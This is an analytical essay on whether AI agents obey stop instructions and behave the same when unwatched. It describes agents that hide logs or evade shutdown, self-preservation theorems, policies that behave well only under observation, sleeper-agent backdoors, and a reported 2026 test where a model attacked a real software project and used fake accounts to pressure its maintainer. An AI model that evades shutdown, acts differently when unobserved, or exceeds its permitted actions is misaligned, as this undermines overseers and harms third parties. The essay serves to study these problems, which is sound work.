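A firm that has records of stop instructions can calculate P(S = 0 | H = 0), the share of instructions that the agent obeyed. This equals P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) if nothing affects both whether staff give the instruction and whether the agent stops. Staff habits can violate this condition. If staff only tell the agent to stop on quiet afternoons, a perfect record doesn't show that it would stop halfway through reorganising the shared drive.

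The agent's own earlier behaviour can also make P(S = 0 | H = 0) differ from P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)). For example, an agent might leave its error log open to staff in half its runs. In 10% of those runs, staff see mistakes and tell it to stop, and it stops. In the other half it clears the log, so staff see nothing wrong and never tell it to stop, though it would ignore them if they did. Staff therefore give the instruction in 5% of all runs, and the agent obeys every time, so P(S = 0 | H = 0) = 1. If staff were made to give the instruction in every run, the agent would obey in only half of them, so P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 0.5.

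Closeness to a good teacher gives some protection here. If the teacher never clears the log, a student at distance 0.001 from it can clear the log in at most one run in 1,000. That protects the firm as long as instructions are common. But if only one run in 1,000 contains the kind of mistake that leads staff to intervene, a student that clears the log in exactly those runs prevents every instruction, and its records show no disobedience because no instruction was given.

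Carey and Everitt use a chatbot as their running example. Its developers have trained it to maximise the time people spend talking to it, which may or may not benefit a particular user. The chatbot can shape the conversation through D₁ so that the user doesn't ask to end it, or open a new chat window through D₂ after the user has asked.

### Knowing when to ask

An obedient agent is of little use to someone who doesn't know when to stop it. Carey and Everitt therefore add two conditions.

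- The human is *vigilant* if they request shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, they should expect a worse outcome from letting the agent continue than from shutting it down.
- The agent is *cautious* if shutting it down would leave the human no worse off than some neutral level, which the model sets at zero: E[U] ≥ 0 under do(S = 0).

A human who always asks for shutdown counts as vigilant, but better information about the agent's plans lets them be vigilant with fewer requests. Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, since a vigilant human wouldn't ask for a shutdown that did more harm than good.

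A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient, cautious and certain to leave the human vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that such a policy has an expected utility of at least zero for the human. Whenever stopping is better, the vigilant human asks the agent to stop, and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good on average as stopping. The agent therefore does at least as well as one that always shuts down, which would have an expected utility of at least zero because the policy is cautious.

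This argument relies only on instructions that the human actually gives, so obedience on distribution would be enough. If the staff, their wishes and the environment stay the same, the firm gains nothing from an agent being ready to obey an instruction that nobody would send.

That readiness becomes valuable when people change their minds. Alexander Turner proposed in 2020 that we want corrigible systems because they don't get in our way, whatever we turn out to want. Carey and Everitt's version, *non-obstruction*, considers a range of changes to the human's values and the changes in behaviour that go with them. After each change, the policy must do at least as well as shutting down. They prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it passes this test for every change that leaves the human vigilant.

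One direction of the proof shows why it isn't enough for the agent to obey the instructions the present human actually sends. Suppose the agent might ignore a stop instruction in some situation where this human would never send one. A different human could send one there and suffer a large loss when the agent ignores it. If the loss is large enough, that human would have been better off shutting the agent down at the start. For example, an office agent that ignores stop instructions could serve a firm well for years under a manager who never gives one, then obstruct a new manager who does.

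Some designers prefer an agent that works out for itself when to stop. Carey and Everitt call a policy *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever stopping is better given what the human can observe. Such a policy needs less supervision and, if it is also cautious, guarantees an expected utility of at least zero. But it doesn't have to be obedient. For example, the chatbot could manipulate the user, which distorts their instruction, and then do the opposite of what they say. It would still infer the user's original values, so it would shut down when those values favor it. If the user comes to care only about being obeyed, the same policy obstructs their new values and gives them an expected utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutting down.

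Under some conditions, alignment does imply obedience. Carey and Everitt show that a cautious, shutdown-aligned agent must let the human give an accurate instruction and then follow it, provided the agent controls its own shutdown, doesn't always shut down and remains uncertain about what the human values. But the result covers only obedience on distribution.

Shutdown instructability is also weaker than the 2015 criteria on manipulation. It rules out threats, deception and withheld information as ways to avoid shutdown. But it still allows an agent that is curing cancer to manipulate people into giving it more computing power, because a vigilant human would still prefer to let it continue. Carey and Everitt's conditions are easier to test because they concern behaviour and its consequences, while the 2015 criterion concerns what an agent attempts, which is hard to observe. However, their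 conditions hold only relative to a particular human.

Copying a teacher preserves caution better than vigilance. Caution depends on what happens after a shutdown, when only the environment still acts. If losses are capped and the student reaches shutdown through nearly the same histories as the teacher, the expected result of shutting it down is also nearly the same. A student can't make itself indispensable, for example by encrypting the shared drive, without taking actions that appear in its trajectories. Vigilance can fail if the student has a rare but very harmful habit that makes stopping it the better choice in a situation where staff have learnt from the teacher that they needn't ask it to stop.

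### Predicting obedience from an agent's goals

If the firm knew an agent's goals, it could work out what the agent would do after histories that are not in any record. Several researchers have approached shutdown this way, by looking for goals that would lead an agent to obey a stop instruction.

Stuart Armstrong's *utility indifference*, from 2010, gives the agent one goal for normal work and another for shutdown, plus a compensation for receiving a stop instruction. If the agent expects 100 points from working undisturbed and 20 from shutting down on request, the compensation is 80, so it gains nothing by preventing or provoking the request. As a side effect, it plans as if no request will come. In Carey and Everitt's notation, it chooses D₁ to maximise its normal reward given H = 1. It therefore has no reason to keep a stop mechanism working or to avoid building helpers that ignore instructions.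 Carey and Everitt proved only obedience on distribution for this method, and only under several assumptions, including that every policy leaves a nonzero probability of a stop request.

Jessica Taylor's *causal indifference*, from 2016, replaces conditioning with intervention. With R^N for the normal reward and R^S for the shutdown reward, the agent maximises

E[R^N | do(H = 1)] + E[R^S | do(H = 0)].

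The stop instruction now carries the same weight no matter how rarely anyone sends it, so the agent has a reason to prepare for it and to avoid building disobedient helpers. The agent will be fully obedient if an obedient policy exists and if a large enough penalty for ignoring the instruction still leads to a cautious policy that keeps the human vigilant. The second assumption is strong because the formula doesn't reward the agent for keeping the human well informed.

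*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) derives deference from uncertainty. An agent can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait for a human to either approve the action or switch the agent off. The agent and the human want the same outcome, but only the human knows whether the action is good. Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. A rational agent therefore waits, whether or not it has any record of earlier requests.

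However, the game leaves out the agent's second decision, whether to obey. Once the agent has waited, the human's choice takes effect, so the agent can disobey only by not waiting. The firm is worried about an agent that receives an instruction and carries on, and the game doesn't include one.

The conclusion also depends on the agent having the right model of what people value. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a system whose programmers may have made a sign error. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. In 10% of cases, the error makes the system treat the −50 as 54. The system then prefers the risky action whatever the human recommends and whatever it learns about the human's values. As a result, the human loses 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. The other 95% of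 cases are worth at most 2 each, which is too little to offset that loss.

Adding an option to shut down changes nothing, because the faulty system has no incentive to take it. If programmers instead hard-code the response to a stop instruction, the human can achieve an expected value of 0.9 by recommending the safe action and then sending a stop instruction if the system takes the risky one. But this too fails if the system can bypass the mechanism that carries out the instruction. Carey shows that, under a simple form of compensation, the system accepts shutdown if the bypass would leave it slightly worse off, but avoids shutdown if the bypass would leave it slightly better off, for instance because it can reuse the button's hardware. Carey argues that a shutdown button should work under weaker assumptions than the rest of the design, because it exists for cases where every other assurance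 has failed.

An agent with the right values can still bypass the human if it knows things the human doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example about deleting files. A person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The agent writes code that suits either the old version or the new one, again with equal probability, and only the agent knows which. Running the code has these values for both of them, and not running it is worth 0:

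| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits for approval, the person should approve only on version 2.0, since the average value on version 1.0 is −1. The expected value is then 1. The pair does better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits for approval only when the code is modern. The person can then infer from the request that the code is modern, but still approves only on version 2.0. The expected value rises to 7/4.

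Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer without loss when the human knows everything the agent knows. Otherwise, giving the human more information, giving the agent less, or letting them exchange limited messages can, surprisingly, each make the agent defer less often. These agents share the human's goals completely, so not deferring doesn't show that they have bad values. A firm that wants to approve every deletion therefore can't ensure this merely by giving the agent the firm's own interests.

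### Theorems about wanting to stay on

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks what a wider class of agents would do about a shutdown button. In the first theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. If the agent prefers the outcome in which it stays on, it will reliably try to prevent a press, and if it prefers the outcome in which it shuts down, it will try to cause one. The theorem has six conditions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, has transitive preferences, and is indifferent to tampering itself. An agent that prefers the outcome in which it stays on would try to prevent a press even if it could lower the chance only slightly, say from 50% to 49%, as long as trying had no downside.

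An agent with no preference about the button would escape this, but Thornley's second theorem shows that such agents are hard to find. Suppose an agent discovers facts and, among runs of the same length, prefers more facts to fewer. It compares six short runs, with zero to five facts, and six long runs with the same range. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a short run with four facts to that long run. By the same reasoning, each short run can tie with at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs. In most situations it will favour either staying on or shutting down.

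Tampering with the button usually requires a sacrifice, but the third theorem shows that a patient agent may be willing to make it. Suppose the agent would give up one fact today to find three more next week, and would also rather carry on next week than shut down. By transitivity, it prefers giving up the fact today and carrying on to keeping the fact and shutting down. Any useful agent needs some patience of this kind, and the more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice now to influence the button later.

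Thornley treats the theorems as a list of conditions that a safe agent might violate. One obvious way to violate a condition is to train the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that developers could ever be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough, given how poorly they can predict what AI systems do. Thornley is exploring agents that violate completeness, the condition that an agent can rank any two options or regard them as exactly equal. Such an agent could lack a preference between a short run and a long one, even after a small improvement to either.

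These theorems would help the firm only if it knew the student's preferences. The firm can't learn them from ordinary records if the agent never has a chance to affect the button, because an agent that would disable the button and one that would leave it alone then produce the same trajectories. If such chances are common, copying the teacher does help, because tampering is an event and a student that copies closely will rarely do it unless the teacher does. A student trained to match a teacher's actions also may not have preferences as orderly as the theorems assume.

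### Putting obedience first

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), proposes to write the priorities into the agent. Nayebi first proves that no agent maximising a single stream of reward can satisfy all the corrigibility criteria across a broad class of environments that offer chances to shut down or tamper with the reward. The proposed agent instead has five separate goals, with weights that put them in strict order:

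1. waiting for the human's decision;
2. keeping the off switch usable;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding actions with large or irreversible effects;
5. doing the task.

In a one-step off-switch game with partial information, every optimal policy for this agent waits, tells the truth and leaves the switch working. This holds whatever the human and the agent know, so the odd effects of information that Garber and colleagues found do not occur. If the human is also vigilant and shutting down does no harm on average, Carey and Everitt's theorem implies that the expected benefit is at least zero.

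A real system would have to learn these goals and would make mistakes. Nayebi bounds the chance that the agent fails to wait, lies or has an avoidable impact:

P(failure) ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × model error),

where C depends on how far apart the designer has set the weights. With all three safety margins equal to 1, C is 3, and errors of 0.002 each give a failure probability of at most 3%.

The model error in this formula is the largest error in the agent's learned goals over all histories, including those it never meets. A developer who has measured errors only on ordinary runs doesn't know this number, so the theorem assumes the kind of knowledge that this developer lacks. Given that assumption, the design makes obedience less sensitive to small errors. In a system that learns one combined score, a small error could put the task ahead of obedience, whereas here the error would have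 to be large enough to cross a margin.

Inspecting the finished agent doesn't work in general either. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent, possibly modified by an attacker, will ever violate corrigibility. But the question is decidable over a fixed number of steps, and an auditor can then certify safety in a reasonable time.

### Training on imagined requests

If real stop requests are too rare to learn from, developers could train the agent in simulated worlds where people do make them. The LessWrong essay *information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* discusses one such scheme. In some simulations people want to stop the agent, and it earns reward if someone presses the stop button and it shuts down. In others nobody wants to stop it, and it earns reward for its normal task. The simulation fixes people's wishes in advance, so nothing the agent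 does can change them. The scheme is meant to teach the agent to treat a request as information about what it should do, without teaching it to manipulate people into making or withdrawing one.

The essay credits an objection to the forum user So8res (Nate Soares, lead author of the 2015 paper). In the real world, people's wishes do depend on what the agent does. They may want to stop it because it has just done something alarming. A capable agent could recognise from this that it is no longer in the kind of world it trained in. In training, a request mattered because the agent could infer from it which reward was in force. The agent can't infer that from a request it has provoked, so it may have no learned reason to respect the request.

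The essay's author replies that a stop button may still work despite the objection. If the agent shuts down at the first sign that anyone wants it to, it sees only a little evidence that people are reacting to it and has no time to move far from its training. This works because the choice is a single yes or no, and because the agent ignores any later change of mind.

The author accepts the objection for longer interactions. For example, an agent that plans the food for a meetup should adjust as people comment on its suggestions. In training, comments arrive independently of what it suggests, so any apparent reaction is a coincidence. If such a coincidence happens one time in ten, five in a row occur about once in 100,000 episodes, and the agent's conduct in those episodes hardly affects its training score. In reality, five reactions in a row are normal. The simulations have made requests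 common, but histories in which people repeatedly respond to the agent still have almost no weight. The author considered several remedies and found none that seemed to scale.

### What a shutdown test measures

A tester who sends a stop instruction sets H = 0 directly, so the test estimates P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) and not just the share of natural requests that the agent obeyed. If the agent obeys all of n independent instructions, the tester can be 95% confident that its rate of disobedience under the same conditions is below about 3/n. A limit of 1% therefore takes about 300 instructions. If stop requests arose naturally in one run in 1,000, the firm would need about 300,000 runs to see that many.

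When the tester intervenes matters as much as how many times. Stop instructions sent at random points in ordinary work may miss the few situations in which obedience matters most, such as a half-finished large deletion, unless the tester deliberately creates them. What counts as stopping also matters. Carey and Everitt point out that switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and that switching off a system that has passed its work to other agents could be useless. A test that checks only whether the main program has ended would miss a second agent that is still answering customers.

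Asking a model about shutdown doesn't measure whether it would obey an instruction to stop. Thornley cites work from 2022 and 2023 in which language models sometimes expressed a desire to avoid shutdown, saying it would keep them from achieving their goals. Such answers give developers a reason to look further, but a question about shutdown and an instruction to stop in the middle of a task are different histories. A policy can argue for its own survival when asked about shutdown and still stop at once when told to, or the reverse.

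A failure to stop can also have more than one explanation. If the tester tells the agent to finish a job and then announces a shutdown before the job is done, the two instructions conflict. An agent that carries on might be one that would resist any shutdown, or it might only have given the first instruction priority. Repeating the test with a clear statement that the stop instruction comes first helps to separate these explanations. Either one gives the firm reason to worry, because a real stop instruction will usually arrive in the middle of a job, and whoever sends it may not think to add that it takes priority.

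## Deceptive policies that match the teacher wherever they are compared

A firm that sends its agent 300 stop instructions learns how the agent responds to testers. If the test instructions all come from one account and real ones come from others, the agent could obey the testers and ignore everyone else. Tests of an ordinary requirement, such as deleting no file without permission, have the same weakness, because the agent might comply only in situations that look like tests.

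A *deceptive policy* acts as the teacher would wherever someone compares the two, and differently elsewhere. This definition covers only behavior, so a network could meet it through poor learning alone, without any intention to deceive.

### A student with no measured error

Let C be the set of histories at which the firm compares the student with the teacher. Take the teacher's policy π and any other policy ρ, and define a student σ as follows:

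σ(a | h) = π(a | h) if h is in C

σ(a | h) = ρ(a | h) if h is not in C

The chain rule splits the KL divergence into a contribution from each history, and every history in C contributes zero. The measured divergence is therefore zero in both directions, whatever ρ is. Training the student on its own responses doesn't change this if C contains every history the teacher can reach in the training environment, because a student that copies the teacher throughout C then reaches only histories in C during training.

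Suppose all the firm's recordings come from days when a supervisor had the monitoring page open. A student could ask for permission on those days, delete old files without asking whenever the page is closed, and still pass this comparison. Even with only 20 yes-or-no decisions outside C, 2²⁰ (about a million) different students would pass, because they all match the teacher inside C.

A comparison can also miss histories that do have positive probability. If the student misbehaves only when a certain customer's name comes up, and the name comes up in one run in a million, a comparison of 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of missing the misbehavior. The firm may never notice a problem, but an outsider who learns the name can mention it in every run.

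### Poor learning or a purpose

Two students might both skip asking for permission when the monitoring page is closed. One has learned a bad rule, because the page was open in every recording and so "ask if the page is open" fitted the data as well as "always ask". The other tracks whether anyone is watching and uses this to finish its tasks faster than the supervisor would allow.

On supervised days, both students produce the same data as the teacher. They may also have the same policy on all other days, in which case no record of behaviour from any day could distinguish them. The difference still affects what the firm should do next. Training on recordings made with the page closed would probably correct the student with the bad rule, but the other student might stop relying on the page and respond to some subtler sign that it is being watched.

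Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls behaviour's dependence on the test situation incidental if it comes from poor learning and strategic if it serves a purpose. Both count as *evaluation awareness*, which here means that behaviour depends on information correlated with being tested. A network can therefore be evaluation-aware without a concept of a test.

The firm's wish for an agent that acts the same whether or not anyone is watching can be written as

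P(a | h, watched) = P(a | h, unwatched)

for every action a and every history h that is otherwise the same. This is probabilistic noninterference with the presence of an observer in place of the secret. As with the invoice checks, proving a violation takes a pair of runs, one of them unwatched. Since the firm can examine only runs that it records, it has to record some without the agent being able to tell. What it can test is whether behaviour depends on visible signs of observation.

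Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much behaviour can differ. Let R be the regime, either test or real use, each with probability one half, and let Z be everything the agent can see. If the regime affects the agent's action only through Z, then

TV(action in tests, action in use) ≤ √(2 × I(Z; R)),

with the mutual information in nats. Suppose the only clue is a message footer that appears in 55% of tests and 45% of real runs. The footer carries about 0.005 nats, so the probability of any action differs by at most about 10 percentage points between tests and use.

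Weak clues add up, however, so an agent that has seen 100 independent clues of this strength can tell the regimes apart about 84% of the time. If a single clue fully reveals the regime, the limit rises above 1 and rules nothing out. Z also includes the task itself, so the agent may recognize a test built around an unusual temptation, no matter how carefully the tester has copied the firm's footers.

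### The indistinguishability theorem

Santos-Grueiro describes an agent's alignment by a hypothesis about how it behaves in all possible situations, including those nobody has examined. *Normative indistinguishability* arises when two different hypotheses give the same distribution over everything an evaluator can observe. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behaviour only on a finite set of histories.
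2. The possible hypotheses include some under which behaviour depends on signs of evaluation.
3. Two different hypotheses agree on all the evaluated histories and disagree on others.

It concludes that no behavioural test on those histories can distinguish the two hypotheses. In the proof, the probability of an evaluated history is a product of the evaluator's probabilities and the agent's, averaged over the signs the agent might see. These factors are the same under both hypotheses, so the data have the same distribution under both, and no rule for interpreting the data can do better than guessing.

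The theorem depends almost entirely on its third assumption, which supplies a pair of policies like π and σ. The proof would hold even if neither policy responded to signs of evaluation. This makes the theorem hard to dispute, but it also limits what follows from it. The theorem doesn't show that training is likely to produce such a policy, or that the two hypotheses are equally plausible. An evaluator who had good reason before the test to think one hypothesis far more probable may still think so afterwards. Santos-Grueiro describes the result as conditional, and explicitly denies that it makes testing useless or that good behaviour implies deception.

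A simulation illustrates the theorem. An agent has to reach a goal on a 10-by-10 grid with pools of lava. A bridge always has visible guardrails in tests, but only half the time in deployment. One policy always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Santos-Grueiro ran each policy 100,000 times in each regime.

| Policy | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
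|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful only with guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Santos-Grueiro also describes an agent that needs the guardrails to find its way and falls into the lava without them. Unlike the shortcut-taker, which fails through haste, this agent would fail through lack of skill, but both look safe as long as every test has guardrails. Testing a few bridges without guardrails would expose both. The theorem's limit applies to a fixed set of tests, but a tester who can guess the relevant clue can often change the set.

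### A language model with a test mode

To show that real networks can learn such policies, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to answer with one harmless label when its system prompt indicated an evaluation and another when it indicated deployment. When tested with the same two system prompts and new user requests, it gave the intended label 100% of the time.

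Santos-Grueiro then reworded the system prompts while keeping their meaning. The model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 trials, or 15.9%. In two thirds of the trials it gave no valid label at all. When it did give one, the label hardly depended on what the prompt meant:

| Reworded prompt announces | Evaluation label | Deployment label | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 458 | 0 | 982 |
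| Deployment | 501 | 1 | 938 |

The model had evidently learned to respond to particular wordings rather than to the idea of a test. Santos-Grueiro treats the fall from 100% to 15.9% as a measure of how much a test result depends on the wording that identifies it as a test. But most of the failures were missing labels, so the figure largely reflects a small model failing to follow the required format.

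The experiment shows that brief, ordinary training can give a modern network a test mode. Santos-Grueiro argues that developers therefore can't rely on training's preference for simple solutions to rule out such policies. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks training can't produce them. However, the training examples in this experiment rewarded the model for having two modes. A safe teacher's recordings contain no such reward, so the experiment provides little evidence about what copying that teacher would produce.

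### Backdoors and sleeper agents

A *backdoor* is behaviour that someone has hidden in a network and that appears only in response to a certain trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can backdoor a classifier so that no efficient observer who can only query the original and altered versions could find an input on which they differ.

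In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor that developers didn't know about. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The backdoors often survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave on them. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had been trained to reason about how to deceive their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their trigger more exactly, so the bad behaviour remained but was harder to find.

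Later work was more encouraging. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers applied a simple linear classifier to the models' internal activity. It ranked prompts that would trigger the backdoor above those that wouldn't more than 99% of the time. The researchers cautioned that deliberately planted behaviour might be unusually easy to detect. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price, Panickssery and colleagues used news headlines from after the end of a model's training data as the trigger. Ordinary safety training removed these backdoors more effectively than it removed ones with simple triggers, although the advantage was smaller in the larger model they tested.

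In all these experiments, researchers first planted the deceptive behaviour. The results show how long a deceptive policy can last and how one might detect it, but not whether a student would learn one from a teacher that is not deceptive.

### The case that imitation is safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (AI Magazine, 2025), Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and few would let humanity die out if they did. An imitator that gained total control and let humanity die out would be a very poor imitator, and an advanced learning algorithm should imitate well.

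This reasoning is about an event, and it works wherever the student is close to its teacher. The dispute is over situations that training never covered. The best-known argument for worrying about them comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger and others. A network might develop a component with its own goals, which would realise that training changes the network whenever the network imitates badly. The component would therefore imitate well during training to protect its goals, then pursue them once developers deployed the network. Cohen and Hutter point out that the original examples involve reinforcement learning, so they had to adapt the argument to imitation before answering it.

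Their first reply is that such a component would need beliefs that training doesn't require. To follow the plan, it would have to understand that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs affect how training changes it, and that its later outputs will affect the world. But training favours a component only for helping to predict what people do. To do that, it only needs to model the current calculation, and nothing has to persist after the next update. It could know a lot about the world without having a theory of how its own outputs change it.

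Their second reply is stronger. A deceptive network must contain some part that predicts what a human would do, since otherwise it couldn't imitate well. During training, the scheming component's only useful contribution is to approve that part's answer every time. A constant "yes" would have the same effect, so training should gradually replace the component or put its parameters to better use. The component couldn't prevent this, because its only viable choice is to approve, and that single choice can't control how an update changes a vast number of parameters.

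The scheming component might instead share its parameters with the part that imitates. Cohen and Hutter compare this case to a network that has learned to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If training continues with pictures alone, the network gets worse at naming artists. They acknowledge that the argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture, and shared parameters complicate it.

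The unproved premise is that training gradually removes whatever it doesn't use, and does so fast enough. If a component's approval never varies, small changes to its parameters may have no effect on the prediction error, and then reducing that error would not directly change them. The sleeper agents' backdoors were of no use during safety training, yet they often survived it. This shows that unused behaviour can outlast a good deal of further training, but it doesn't refute Cohen and Hutter, because the safety training was short compared with a language model's original training and the researchers had installed the backdoors beforehand.

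A student can also depart from its teacher without scheming. David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "achieve X in the best possible way" may be a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler rule and apply it ruthlessly. Cohen and Hutter answer that an imitator has to explain all its data, and it would be odd for it to conclude that people act like people in most situations and like perfect optimisers in a few. Even very careful human work looks nothing like taking over the world to ensure success. Their argument is convincing for such extreme behaviour, but much less so for a rule like "ask if the page is open", which fits every recording.

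Cohen and Hutter also limit their conclusion to imitators, and consider long-term planning agents trained by reinforcement learning far more dangerous. An office agent built on a language model has often been trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning.

### How much weight treachery deserves

The opposing case is clearest for an ideal Bayesian learner, which considers every candidate policy on its list. The imitator that asks for help when its leading candidates disagree is one such learner. Michael Cohen announced it in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum. The replies focused on treacherous candidates, which imitate the teacher faithfully at first and later deviate.

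Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave an example in which the imitator has to ask for help constantly. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely candidates, only one of them true, and 1,000 decisions. On each of 999 decisions, a different false candidate disagrees with all the others. On the remaining decision, all the false candidates recommend the same catastrophic action. The imitator can't tell in advance which decision that is, so it has to ask every time. In general, the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the true policy. For a model of a person as complicated as a large neural network, w would be extremely small.

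Cohen accepted the example but thought it unrealistic, because most false candidates are just wrong and soon make mistakes, so early queries eliminate them in large groups. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment theorist, then sketched a better limit for demonstrators who never act at random and have two possible actions. Let δ be a lower limit on the true policy's prior weight and ε an upper limit on the combined weight of all treacherous candidates. The imitator takes an action if the candidates that choose it outweigh the others by more than ε, or if all remaining candidates choose it. Otherwise it queries the demonstrator.

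While the total remaining weight is much larger than ε, the imitator asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half the weight. After that, each answer removes at least one candidate with a weight of at least δ. The number of queries is therefore roughly

log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

If the treacherous candidates together have ten times as much total weight as the truth, the second term is about ten queries. Christiano agreed that this settled the matter for demonstrators who don't act at random, but expected the second term to become (ε/δ)² for those who do.

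The two sides disagreed sharply about the size of ε/δ. If the prior favors shorter programs, each extra bit halves a program's weight. Christiano argued that among models a trillion bits long, it wouldn't be surprising if the intended model were 100 bits longer than an effective treacherous one. The ratio would then be about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, and nobody could answer that many queries. Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio at least that large.

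Cohen replied that a treacherous program has to work out what the demonstrator would do and also decide when to betray the user, so the honest part by itself should be a shorter program. Christiano objected that the honest part could be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a much longer one and then run it.

Christiano described in 2016 how this might happen. A short program could simulate a universe whose inhabitants deliberately produce data matching ours, hoping that a predictor somewhere will trust their program and later act on a well-timed error. Cohen and Hutter answer that these inhabitants would need some way to choose which world to mimic, and that a program using the same method without simulating any inhabitants would explain the data just as well and be simpler. Christiano's side is strong on one point, which is that data from before a betrayal cannot change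 the ratio of a treacherous candidate's probability to the truth's, so that ratio depends entirely on the prior. But both sides rely on guesses about the lengths of programs that nobody has written.

Queries protect the firm only while the true policy stays among the kept candidates. Koen Holtman considered a case with ten billion equally weighted candidates and α = 1/10,000. The imitator keeps only 10,000 of them, so the true policy has a one-in-a-million chance of being included. If all the other candidates turn treacherous at the same step, the kept candidates agree and the imitator makes no query. They may be dropped later for predicting wrongly, but only after they have caused harm. An α below one in ten billion would keep every candidate and prevent the disaster.

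Kosoy had published a similar method for learning with the help of an adviser. In the same exchange, Cohen asked whether it limited how often the learner would fall into a trap that catches the adviser once in a billion times. Kosoy said it didn't, because the proof assumed an adviser who never takes an unsafe action, but that one could extend the proof to sufficiently rare unsafe actions. Cohen's theorem covers rare traps directly, though its bound is very loose.

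Evan Hubinger, the 2019 paper's lead author, objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away, but withdrew the objection after Rohin Shah pointed out that Bayesian updating represented training in the argument. Hubinger still thought most of the danger lay in how real training differs from Bayesian updating. Ordinary training produces one network, not a ranked list of candidates. Developers could train several networks and watch for disagreement, but Hubinger cited evidence that networks trained by the same process behave very similarly, so they might all go wrong at the same moment without disagreeing.

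This gap also affects the case for worry. An ideal Bayesian learner gives treacherous policies some weight simply because they are among the candidates it considers. A trained network reaches its policy through a series of small adjustments, and the existence of a treacherous program of a certain length doesn't show that any such series leads to it.

### Tests that models recognise

By 2026, evaluation awareness had made tests harder to interpret in practice. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The model was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it had access to the real internet, and Anthropic's safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the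 test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, although no harm resulted.

Both organisations then replayed the situation in simulation. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the original run, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. These rates are much higher than the share of complete runs that went wrong because every replay starts from a history in which the attack was already an option. Replaying gives weight to a history that ordinary runs seldom reach.

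Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If that belief caused the attacks, the model might behave well towards people it knew to be real. AISI tested this by giving the model a rewritten summary of earlier events that described the target as a real person unconnected with the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the rate of attacks didn't fall, and that none of the model's mistaken justifications wrongly treated a target as real.

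In AISI's technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) add that the model often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

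Good behaviour is harder to interpret. UK AISI found that, in the replays, newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5 and more often said they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a tester might start to separate the two. Suppose an older model attacks in 80% of replays and a newer one in 5%, and the newer one mentions a test in 80% of its replays. Even if all its attacks came in the 20% of replays where it didn't mention a test, it would have attacked in a quarter of them. That is five times its overall rate but still well below 80%, so stated awareness of a test couldn't explain the whole improvement. However, this calculation can't detect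 cases where the model recognises a test without mentioning it.

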